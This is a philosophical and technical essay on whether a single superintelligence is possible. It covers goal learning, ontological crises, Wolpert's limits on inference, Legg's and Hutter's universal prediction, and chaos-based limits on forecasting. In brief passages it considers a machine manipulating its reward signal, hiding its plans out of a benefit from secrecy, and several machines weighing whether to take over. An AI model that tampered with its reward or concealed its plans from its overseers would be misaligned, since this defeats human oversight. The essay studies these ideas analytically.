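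Justifications have to end somewhere. If a machine tests its goal against a deeper value and would discard the goal if the goal fails, serving that value was its final goal all along. If the machine has no deeper value, it may come to believe that nothing justifies making paperclips, but by Hume's argument about motivation, that belief alone need not make it stop. An engineer could build an agent that drops any goal it cannot justify, but general intelligence alone does not seem to require that design.

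Even if Totschnig is right, a single superintelligence remains possible, because the machine he describes would be as capable as Bostrom's but would choose its own goals. He concludes that we need not fear a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but also cannot hope for an obedient genie.

### Learning a complicated goal

The discussion so far has assumed that the paperclip machine has a precise goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that anyone could write one down. A definition would have to settle whether staples count as paperclips, whether clips 20 nanometres long count even though they could not hold any paper, and whether ordinary clips still count once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have needed them. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more. Petersen infers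 that a machine must learn any goal of real complexity, and Bostrom agrees that this is true of human values.

It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because learning needs a standard of correctness. If the machine has such a standard, that standard looks like its real final goal, and if it has none, any change to its goal is arbitrary and does not count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He tries to escape it with specificationism, the view in ethics that reasoning can fill in a vague end as well as find the means to a fixed one. His standard is coherence. The machine tries to make its beliefs, plans and possible versions of its goal fit together, and any of them can be revised. If one version both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, the machine has to change something. If it discovers that a material does not exist, it drops the aim of making clips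 from it.

From there Petersen tries to reach ethics. An agent that protects its goal cares whether its future selves will share it. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, and the goal is what connects them. Petersen applies the same connection to the machine's designers. They aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own, so it should treat their intentions as relevant to what its goal is. The designers' goals are in turn not sharply separate from other people's, and he thinks making everyone's goals cohere is close to ethical reasoning. On this argument, a machine designed to make paperclips would end up wanting to make ones that somebody could use.

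The backward step is doubtful. A machine has a reason to influence its successors, because what they do will affect whether it achieves its present goal. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' intentions, because doing so would not help it achieve that goal, unless its makers had already built it to treat those intentions as evidence of what it should seek. Coherence doesn't give it a reason either. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula might want as much suffering in the world as possible.

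Petersen's technical model, a scheme that Bostrom takes from Daniel Dewey, has the same gap. The machine considers every possible utility function and weights each by the probability that it is the right one, according to a "value criterion". Petersen concedes that this mostly moves the problem to the criterion. The machine would revise its guesses about its goal as it learned, but the rule for judging them would still come from outside. His argument gives good reason to expect a superintelligence to spend effort working out what its goal is, but weaker reason to expect the results to be ethical. He puts the chance that they automatically would be at about 30%. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as maximising the number of objects of one exact alloy, shape and size.

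### Many values instead of one

All of these arguments assume that an agent has one final goal, even if it does not yet know exactly what that goal is. The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolved agents have no such goal. Natural selection gave them what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal tests that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. Bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. More abstract selectors came later, such as feelings, beliefs and social norms. Each responds to its own circumstances, they often conflict, and the animal never adds them up into a single number. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because when one selector favours something extreme, others tend to restrain it.

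Heylighen also makes a computational argument. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than anything could examine. The real world has far more possibilities. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other things. People manage because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, manage because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them and that a single-minded maximiser would be paralysed.

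Heylighen's chess example supports the opposite conclusion. AlphaZero has one fixed goal, winning, and it plays better than any human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because it has learned which moves are worth considering. Those learned judgments do the filtering that Heylighen says an agent needs, and they all serve that one goal. He can fairly answer that chess is a closed world with clear rules. But no agent can search exhaustively, however many values it has, so this limit rules out only a perfect maximiser, and an agent with one goal and good rules of thumb could still be formidable.

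Heylighen also says that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. This prediction about how trained systems behave does not follow from the size of the search space. He also thinks that such systems have no goals of their own and that users supply them, which is the sceptic's first premise.

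Having many values weakens the argument that an agent would protect its goal, because the agent has no single standard for judging a change. Petersen discusses Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who did not care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her there. A mind with conflicting values might alter itself in much the same way, acting on one set of values to prevent itself from later acting on another. The outcome would depend on which set was guiding it at the time. Such a mind could still be generally intelligent, since people have conflicting values and are generally intelligent.

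### When the model changes and the goal does not

A machine's goal can also become unclear without any decision to change it. The machine describes the outcomes it values using a model of the world. Because its knowledge is limited, the model is incomplete and partly wrong, and a machine that learns will eventually replace parts of it. These may include the parts it used to describe its goal, so the sceptic's premise about knowledge bears on the premise about goals.

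de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named the problem. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model recognises, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may have no clear meaning. His example is a machine that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

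He proposes to translate the goal. For each state s in the new model, a function φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each state t in the old one. The new state's value is then the average of the old values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

De Blanc chooses φ, which maps the new model onto the old one, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible in what happens after each action and what the machine's sensors report. In his example, a machine believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The program tried ten random starting points, and its best solution matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. Under this mapping, the machine should still go to the right-hand end.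 De Blanc thinks most people would say the same, though he allows that someone might just about argue for the square before it, since the corridor is longer than expected. He describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

The corridor example has an obvious answer because an end is still an end. It is easy to construct a case at the dam that has no obvious answer. Suppose the machine's goal is the survival of the river's salmon. Its old model contains one salmon population, which either survives, an outcome worth 1, or dies out, an outcome worth 0. Genetic tests then reveal two populations that never interbreed, one that spawns early in the season and one that spawns late, so the new model has four possible outcomes.

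| Outcome in the new model | Matching outcome in the old model | Value if any surviving salmon are enough | Value if every population must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both populations survive | Salmon survive | 1 | 1 |
| Only the early one survives | None | 1 | 0 |
| Only the late one survives | None | 1 | 0 |
| Neither survives | Salmon die out | 0 | 0 |

If the machine releases the water, it is certain that the early salmon population will survive and the late one will be lost. If it holds the water back, there is a 60% chance that both will survive and a 40% chance that neither will. If the goal is for any salmon to survive, releasing scores 1 and holding scores 0.6, so the machine should release the water. If the goal is for every population to survive, releasing scores 0 and holding still scores 0.6, so it should hold the water back.

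Both translations agree with the old goal wherever the old model had a matching outcome. They differ only about outcomes the old model could not describe, so the old goal gives no reason to prefer either. The machine should release the water if v, the value of saving just one population, is above 0.6, but more facts about the river or its fish would not determine v. A matching rule like de Blanc's would produce a figure for v, perhaps a high one if it gave weight to cameras still recording salmon, but whoever chose that rule would be deciding what matters about salmon.

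The argument that an agent protects its goal does not help here either. The paperclip machine could reject ecosystems because it could rank the two futures by its present goal. The salmon machine's present goal assigns no value to the outcomes on which the two translations disagree, so the machine cannot use that goal to choose a translation.

This makes the goal indeterminate, not incoherent. It would be incoherent if no utility function over the new outcomes could be consistent with the old one. But there is one for every v from 0 to 1, and each determines what the machine should do, apart from a tie at exactly 0.6. A more extreme case is a goal that refers to something that does not exist, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Totschnig points out that we could read such a goal as the people who wrote it understood it, or as they would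 have understood it if they had known what we know. On the first reading, a goal of collecting phlogiston gives every possible outcome the same score, so it is consistent but gives the machine no reason to do anything in particular. On the second reading, someone has to work out what the people who wrote the goal would have wanted.

Totschnig thinks that even technical language cannot fix a goal's meaning, because technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of the metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. He concludes that nobody can predict what a learning machine will eventually take its goal to mean. This seems too strong for familiar situations. A new theory has to explain why the old one worked as well as it did, and engineers could still control the temperature of rooms after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. Translations of a goal into a new model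 are more likely to diverge in situations that the old model never covered, and a superintelligence would presumably bring about more of those than we do.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for the changes the builders want in the world, and the machine may try to manipulate the signal. He suggests that programmers could instead specify a family of possible models and translate the goal into all of them before they switch the machine on. Because the programmers' knowledge is limited, they would find it hard to be sure that the family includes the right model.

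Another approach is to make the machine uncertain about the translation, much as in Dewey's scheme. If the salmon machine gives each of the two translations an even chance of being what its makers meant, releasing the water scores 0.5 on average and holding it scores 0.6, so the machine should hold it. If it can ask its makers first, it would score 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8, so asking is worth up to 0.2. But it has this reason to ask only if somebody has already built it to treat the makers' answer as decisive. Without such a rule, two copies of the machine might settle on different values of v, which matters for whether a singleton could last.

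In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom hopes that a machine could keep essentially the same final value from its early development until it became a "galactic superintelligence", while coming to understand that value better. He acknowledges that how to achieve this "remains an open question".

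## Theorems about what a system inside the world can know

The salmon machine got into difficulty because its model of the river was incomplete. David Wolpert, a physicist then at NASA, proved that no system inside the world can have a complete model of it, if a complete model has to guarantee the right answer to every question. By that standard, even a superintelligence with ample sensors, memory and time could not build a complete model that it never had to replace. The proofs in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) assume nothing about the laws of physics or the system's computing power, only that the system is part of the world it is trying to know.

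### Inference devices

Observing, predicting and remembering have the same basic structure. Someone sets something up, by pointing a telescope, programming a computer or querying a record, and ends up with an answer to a question about the world. Wolpert describes this with a set and two functions:

- U is the set of possible histories of the universe. Each member u is one complete history, across all time, that obeys the laws of physics.
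- X is the set-up function. X(u) is the device's set-up in history u, including the question it has to answer.
- Y is the answer function. Y(u) is the device's answer in history u, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

An inference device is the pair (X, Y), where X is the device's set-up and Y is its answer. Both are functions of the universe's complete history, u, because the device is part of the universe. Any other quantity is also a function of u. For example, Γ(u) could be the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon.

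A device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some set-up guarantees the right answer. More exactly, for every value γ that Γ can take, there must be a set-up x such that, in every history where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 if not. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an abstract example with three possible histories. It can be read as a weather forecast:

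| History | Set-up (X) | Answer (Y) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1: "Will it be clear?" | Yes | Clear |
| b | 2: "Will it be cloudy?" | No | Clear |
| c | 1: "Will it be clear?" | No | Cloudy |

Set-up 1 gives the right answer in both histories where it occurs, and so does set-up 2 in the only history where it occurs. The device therefore infers the state of the sky. This may seem too easy, because in this universe nobody asks whether it will be cloudy on a day that turns out cloudy. Wolpert says that his definition is very unrestrictive, and that a device can meet it even by being right by accident. This makes his negative results stronger, because a device that fails such an easy test would also fail a harder one.

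### The question that defeats every device

Suppose someone asks a device, "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because it did answer no.

In Wolpert's terms, the quantity Γ here is the device's own answer function, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a set-up under which Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is always 1 or −1. So every device has at least one function it cannot infer, namely its own answer function.

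A device can sometimes answer a question about itself correctly. If it is asked "Will your answer be yes?", either answer is right. Wolpert also rejects the broader claim that nobody can predict their own future in a way that accounts for the effect of learning the prediction. He points out that adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering, refutes this claim.

The question that the machine gets wrong does not have to mention the machine. Suppose the universe is deterministic and its laws run equally well forwards and backwards. Let H be the set of all states that the universe could reach at noon from a state in which the machine's display shows "yes" at 11 o'clock. The machine is then asked, in time for it to answer at 11, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" The question is about the positions of particles at noon, but the true answer is yes in exactly those cases where the display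 shows no, so the machine will be wrong. More computing power would not help, even of a kind that no ordinary computer could have, and neither would writing the true answer into the machine's program.

Wolpert argues that a team of machines also has a question it cannot answer correctly, even if each machine handles questions the others cannot and an overseer sends each question to the right one. The whole team, including the overseer, is itself a device with a set-up and an answer, so the same limit applies to it.

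So omniscience, in the sense of guaranteed right answers to all questions, is incoherent for anything inside the world. This supports the sceptic's premise about knowledge better than an appeal to finite memory does, because it also covers infinite machines. Even a machine with a perfect record could not prove that it was omniscient. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) points out that if a supposedly omniscient being told us the future, we would have no scientific way to verify its omniscience.

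But for any given quantity, Wolpert's definitions allow some device to infer it, even if another device cannot, except in universes with only two possible histories. The theorem therefore does not identify anything that is hidden from every device.

Wolpert proves a similar result about control. In his sense, a device controls Γ if it can force any question about Γ to have any possible answer, and can give that answer correctly. Control therefore includes inference, so every device also has something it cannot control. Wolpert calls it "semi-control" when a device forces an outcome without having to give the right answer about it, and the liar-style question does not prevent this. The result about control means that no device in the world is omnipotent in the logical sense, but the limit it establishes would be of little use to an opponent.

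A device can also fall short of omniscience by missing the consequences of what it knows. Many formal theories of knowledge do not allow this, so in them someone who learns the product of two huge primes automatically knows the primes, since the product determines them. In 2017 Wolpert defined a stricter notion, "physical knowledge", partly to avoid this absurdity. A device that knows the value of Γ must be able to infer Γ, and in the situation in question it must answer "yes" to the correct value and "no" to the others. His example is a thermometer that can always tell whether the temperature is ten degrees but may be unable to tell whether it is above zero, because a reading of "not ten" covers both five degrees and minus five. In Wolpert's sense, it can know that the temperature is ten degrees without knowing that it is above zero.

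### Two predictors

Wolpert also proves that two "distinguishable" devices cannot weakly infer each other. Devices are distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other.

If one device, A, infers the other, B, then A has a set-up for the question "Will B answer yes?" under which A's answer always matches B's. If B also infers A, then B has a set-up for the question "Will A answer no?" under which B's answer is always the opposite of A's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both set-ups. In that history, A's answer would have to be both the same as B's and the opposite of it, which is impossible.

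Wolpert illustrates this with a grid of squares, each of which holds a purple particle and a yellow particle that point up or down. A history is one square. The purple device's set-up is the row, and its answer is the direction of the purple particle. The yellow device's set-up is the column, and its answer is the direction of the yellow particle. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, the grid needs a row where the two particles always point the same way and a row where they never do:

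| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Row 2 | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |

For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the grid would also need a column where the particles always match and one where they never do. But however big the grid is, every column crosses the row where they always match and the row where they never do, so it contains both a match and a mismatch.

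The condition that the devices are distinguishable matters because two devices whose set-ups constrain each other can infer each other. With three devices, the result depends on exactly how independent they are. Suppose each device has an up-down switch and only combinations with an even number of switches up can occur. Anyone can then set any two switches freely, but those two determine the third. Wolpert shows that in such a world the first device can infer the second, the second the third, and the third the first. If people can set all three switches freely, no such ring is possible.

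### The "monotheism theorem"

Weak inference requires only correct answers. Wolpert also defines a stricter relation, strong inference, which resembles one computer emulating another. Device A "strongly infers" device B if, for every set-up of B and every question about B's answer, A has a set-up that forces B into the chosen set-up and guarantees that A answers the question correctly. The definition also covers a machine that doesn't interfere with B but receives information about how someone has set it up, if we count that information as part of the machine's own set-up.

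No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If B weakly infers A, then B has a set-up under which its answer is always the opposite of A's. If A strongly infers B, then A has a set-up that forces B into that set-up and makes A's answer match B's. The two answers would again have to be both the same and opposite. This argument only requires B to infer A weakly, so if one device strongly infers another, the second cannot even weakly infer the first.

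Wolpert then defines a "reality" as a set U together with a chosen list of devices and other functions. A device is "universal" in that reality if it strongly infers every other device on the list and weakly infers every function on it. Two universal devices would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible, so a reality can have at most one.

"Somewhat tongue in cheek", Wolpert suggests the name "monotheism theorem" for this result together with the one about two predictors. The combined theorem has two parts:

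- At most one device can weakly infer all the others while its set-up remains independent of theirs. Wolpert describes such independence as a limited kind of free will.
- At most one device can be universal, whether or not the set-ups are independent.

This theorem counts against the claim that there cannot be just one superintelligence, even though it limits how much any machine can know about others, because it permits one maximal knower but not two. It also doesn't require any lesser knowers, so a world with one powerful machine and no rivals is consistent with everything Wolpert proves.

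Another of his results even favours a hierarchy. Two independent devices cannot both strongly infer a third, because each could then force the third into a different set-up at the same time. From this he proves that a finite group of devices has exactly one at the top, provided that strong inference links the whole group and that any two devices without a direct link are distinguishable. This ranks the devices by which can emulate which. It doesn't establish that the top device controls the others, so it doesn't show that there must be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

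The monotheism theorem also does not show that a maximal knower exists. If the list contained every function on U, it would include the ones that defeat the candidate, and no device would be universal. To strongly infer B, device A needs two set-ups for each set-up of B, one that makes it agree with B and one that makes it disagree. Wolpert's framework treats a computer at a later time as a separate device, which is a copy of the earlier one if it can do the same computations. A machine with 1,000 set-ups would therefore need 2,000 to strongly infer its later self. Only an infinite machine could do this, and it would be universal for only a moment, because its later self could not also be universal. Wolpert calls this his "intelligent design theorem", again not very seriously. Engineers can build only finite machines, so they could not build the one universal device that the monotheism theorem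 permits.

A similar counting argument limits which questions a device can address. Wolpert calls a device "self-aware" if its state includes both the question it is answering and its answer. Suppose A and B are two such devices, and each can address 100 different yes-or-no questions. B then has 200 possible combinations of question and answer, so A would need 200 questions to have one about each. For any two such devices with finite lists of questions, at least one cannot address every question about the other's combinations. For the same reason, a finite device cannot address every such question about itself.

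### What happens when the world includes chance

All these theorems are about guarantees. In the 2017 paper, Wolpert assigns probabilities to histories and considers devices that only have to be right most of the time, partly by restating results from his earlier paper. To measure a device's accuracy, he finds the set-up that works best for each question about Γ. He scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, calculates the expected score for each question, and averages the results. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

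With this measure, the theorem about two predictors almost disappears. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices that can each predict the other with an accuracy as close to 1 as one likes. With one choice of numbers, his construction looks like this:

| Device A's set-up | Device B's set-up | Probability | Their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 94% | The same |
| Usual | Rare | 2% | Opposite |
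| Rare | Usual | 2% | Opposite |
| Rare | Rare | 2% | Opposite |

A device in its usual set-up answers "Will the other say yes?" and is right in 94 of every 96 cases. In its rare set-up, it answers "Will the other say no?" and is always right. Its accuracy is about 0.98. The contradiction in the proof arises only when one device is in its usual set-up and the other is in its rare one. This happens 4% of the time, and only one of the devices is then wrong.

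Wolpert recovers a strong limit by assuming that each device has two equally likely set-ups and that the two devices' choices of set-up are statistically independent. The product of their accuracies then cannot exceed 1/4. For example, both devices might score 1/2 by always answering one question correctly and guessing on the other. The formulas in his proof also imply that the two scores cannot add up to more than 1, so if one device predicts the other perfectly, the other can do no better than chance. This limit on the product depends on the even split between set-ups. If each device independently adopts its second set-up only 2% of the time, the limit rises from 0.25 to about 0.96.

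Chance also limits the device at the top of the hierarchy, which can emulate every other mind but is not guaranteed to predict better than they do. If A strongly infers B, and B is always right about some quantity, then A can be right about it too. But Wolpert describes a case where B is almost always right and A still does no better than a coin toss. For each of B's set-ups, A needs only one set-up of its own that forces B into it, and those may be the rare circumstances in which B performs badly.

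### How complicated a good predictor must be

Wolpert's devices do not learn, but a superintelligence would have to find patterns in the data it received. A separate group of theorems covers systems that do this. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) suggests calling a predictor universal if it converges on correct predictions for every pattern a computer could generate.

Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts what comes next from the total weight behind each possibility. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the main theorem, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. If any computable probability law generates the data, the method's prediction error is bounded. However, no computer can calculate the weights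 exactly.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be both simple and universal, or at least universal over a large set of simple sequences. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg measured complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. He showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

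The proof uses another contrarian. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by running p on the sequence so far and writing down the digit it did not predict. The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns this sequence. But the program that writes the sequence contains only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the contrarian sequence must have a complexity above n, and the complexity of p must therefore be at least about n.

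A predictor that could learn every sequence that a million-bit program can generate would itself need to be about a million bits long. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit because neither the method nor the sequence that would defeat it is computable.

Legg's theorem gives some support to Benthall's claim that self-modification alone will not produce a superintelligence. Suppose a program keeps rewriting itself without random numbers or contact with the outside world. Each version can be reconstructed from the original program and the number of rewrites so far, so it is more complex than the original by little more than the length of that number. After 10³⁰ rewrites, the gain would be little more than a hundred bits. By Legg's theorem, the range of complexity within which the program can learn every sequence would hardly have grown.

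This argument does not apply to a system that takes in data, since data can supply the missing complexity. It also leaves out speed. A rewritten program may be no more complex than the original and still run a thousand times faster. Nor does a useful predictor need to be able to learn every sequence up to a million bits. Most of those sequences look like noise, and a predictor that failed on all the noise-like ones could still forecast tides and protein structures extremely well.

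### AIXI and universal intelligence

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, now called AIXI, that both predicts and acts. Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis started from the same agent. At each step, AIXI considers every program that fits the observations and rewards it has received so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each plan, it averages the future reward across these programs, allowing for what it would learn along the way. It then takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

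Legg and Hutter later proposed a matching measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. AIXI maximises expected reward under weights of this kind, so it gets the highest possible score.

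AIXI looks like the mind that the sceptics say is impossible, an agent that no other agent can surpass. It begins in ignorance and makes mistakes while it learns, so it isn't omniscient. It also can't exist in any of the environments it considers, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. In the model, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, but it does its calculating outside the environment, where nothing can interrupt it. If AIXI ran the dam, it could learn that opening a certain gate leads to low rewards, but it could not represent the possibility that a flood would destroy the computer doing the calculation.

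Wolpert's theorems do not apply to AIXI as Hutter defines it, because AIXI is not part of the universe. They do apply to any approximation of AIXI that someone builds. Legg's theorem also applies if the approximation is a computable predictor.

Michael Timothy Bennett raises another objection in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. A program does nothing until something interprets it, and the same string of symbols can do different things on different machines. Bennett thinks theories like Hutter's treat software like a mind that exists apart from the hardware that runs it. He calls this "computational dualism", after the view that mind and body are separate substances. He argues that if an agent's behaviour depends on the interpreter, claims about the agent's superiority do too.

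The value of Υ depends on the choice of programming language, because the formula weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe in one language and another takes 20. An agent that earns full reward in the first and nothing in the second scores 2⁻¹⁰ from the pair. An agent with the opposite abilities scores 2⁻²⁰, about a thousand times less. In a language where the lengths are swapped, the ranking is reversed. By a standard theorem, description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever is being described, but a strange enough choice of language can make that amount as large as one likes.

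This matters less for pure prediction, because data eventually outweigh a bad starting point. But an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect those data. If its language gives nearly all the weight to worlds where any movement brings lasting punishment, it will sit still and never find out it was wrong.

Bennett's argument is a good reason to reject the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent in an absolute sense. It is weaker against the usual definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with people in the actual world. A physical machine comes with its hardware, so nobody has to choose an interpreter before testing whether it writes proofs or runs a dam better than human experts. Bennett's own theory treats intelligence as a property of a system embedded in its environment, and he derives upper limits on intelligence from it. He expects general AI to be safer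 and more limited than the theory of AIXI suggests, but he does not conclude that capable machines are impossible.

### A no-go theorem from game theory

The economist Mehmet Ismail comes closer to an argument against superintelligence itself. In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, he models a human and a machine as players in a game and makes four assumptions:

- The machine cannot fully predict the human's strategy.
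- The human has access to the machine's strategy.
- The players are rational.
- The machine is superhuman.

He proves that the four cannot all be true, although any three of them can.

The game of matching pennies helps show why they conflict. Each player shows heads or tails. The machine wins a point if the coins match, and the human wins a point if they differ. If the human knows which side the machine will show, she can show the other and win every time. If the machine chooses at random and she knows only the odds, she can toss her own coin and break even on average, so the machine doesn't outperform her in either case.

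The assumption that the human has access to the machine's strategy is the easiest to doubt. An engineer may have a machine's code and still be unable to work out what it will do before it acts, especially if it thinks much faster than she does. A machine that benefits from secrecy would also have a reason to hide its plans. The assumption that people are unpredictable is also doubtful in many situations. Anyone can play matching pennies by tossing a coin, but a person cannot run a company or defend a city well by choosing every action at random.

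This example also counts against the machine only if "superhuman" covers games like matching pennies. In that game, nobody can have an edge over an opponent who tosses a fair coin, so, like noughts and crosses, it falls under the exception in Arbital's definition of superintelligence. Ismail's theorem is more useful as advice than as a proof of impossibility, and he uses it that way himself. He recommends restricting machines' access to certain data about people and giving selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines.

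### Perfect answers and better answers

The main reply to these theorems is that they rule out perfection, and a superintelligence does not need to be perfect. In 2007 Wolpert made much the same point about his own results, writing that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because we usually want a device to infer a particular set of functions rather than every function. He proved that a single device can infer a whole set of functions under a mild condition, which is that every function in the set takes at least two values on the same proper subset of U.

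That proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because its device passes the lenient test by choosing set-ups where the right answer is always "no". It shows that a device that handles all the questions on a useful list is logically possible. Whether anyone could build one that answers such questions by understanding the world depends on physics and engineering.

A sceptic can fairly object that the questions that defeat a device matter in practice when minds compete, since what a rival will do next is an ordinary question and often the most important one. Wolpert notes that his theorem about two predictors is broader than the liar-style result because it doesn't depend on a specially constructed question. If one device can infer another that is independent of it, the second fails to infer the first's answers.

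However, the theorem allows prediction in one direction. A machine could infer what every human being will do, as long as no human who was independent of it could infer what the machine will do. In the even-split case with chance, if one side predicts perfectly, the other can only guess. People who worry about superintelligence have this situation in mind. The theorems do exclude two independent machines that are each guaranteed to foresee the other. If several such machines already existed, none of them could count on predicting all the others while they could predict it, which might make each more cautious about trying to take over. That would be a reason for several machines to continue to coexist, but it would not explain how there came to be more than one.

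A machine may also need to predict a successor it plans to build, and the theorems of Gödel and Löb then make it further difficult to establish how far it could trust its own reasoning. For questions about rivers, weather or asteroid orbits, where the machine's answer does not affect the outcome, chaos and measurement error limit forecasts far more than any of these proofs do.

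## Physical limits on measurement, computation and prediction

Neil Lawrence writes in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* that Laplace's demon would need the laws of nature, complete data and enough computing power to predict the future. He thinks Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* may have spread the mistaken idea that the demon was Laplace's main point. He also suspects that any definition of intelligence has to refer to time, energy and information, the resources a demon would consume. Physics limits all three, and many of these limits can be calculated.

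### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors about the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, an initial error of δ₀ grows after t days to

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks. With instruments a million times more accurate, the error can double about 20 more times before the forecast fails, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days (reported in Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). At that rate, a million-fold improvement adds about 60 days,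 and the next 60 days require another million-fold improvement.

Chaos theory does not give the value of d. Lorenz (1975) wrote that it "says nothing about the rate of decay" of predictability, and that the first ideas about the rate came from simple numerical models. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to one such model, in which Jule Charney and colleagues found in 1966 that errors doubled every five days. With that doubling time, the formula gives a two-week horizon if the user can tolerate an error about seven times the initial one.

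### The pinball argument

AI Impacts uses this arithmetic to argue that superintelligence would be far from omniscient. It considers a mind with any amount of memory and computing power, limited only by physics. Such a mind might barely outperform people at a task because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that not even this mind can do it well. AI Impacts calls the second case a "low ceiling" and argues that chaos produces many of them.

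Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. Three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the discs. The error grows like this:

1. The ball's path misses the centre of a disc by a distance b, so the ball strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
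2. A second path, a tiny distance db to one side, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. The ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ.
4. By the next disc, they are at least 2L × dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) × db.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the player places the ball to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next one. A player who is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre reaches that point within four bounces, so aiming a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine bounces.

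Heninger says 12 bounces is a limit in principle because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out aiming with better than atomic precision. This limit seems too low. The uncertainty principle matters less for heavier objects, and for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second it allows an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is small enough for about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of the discs would spoil the shot long before that. But the correction illustrates his point, since aiming ten million times more precisely would add only ten bounces.

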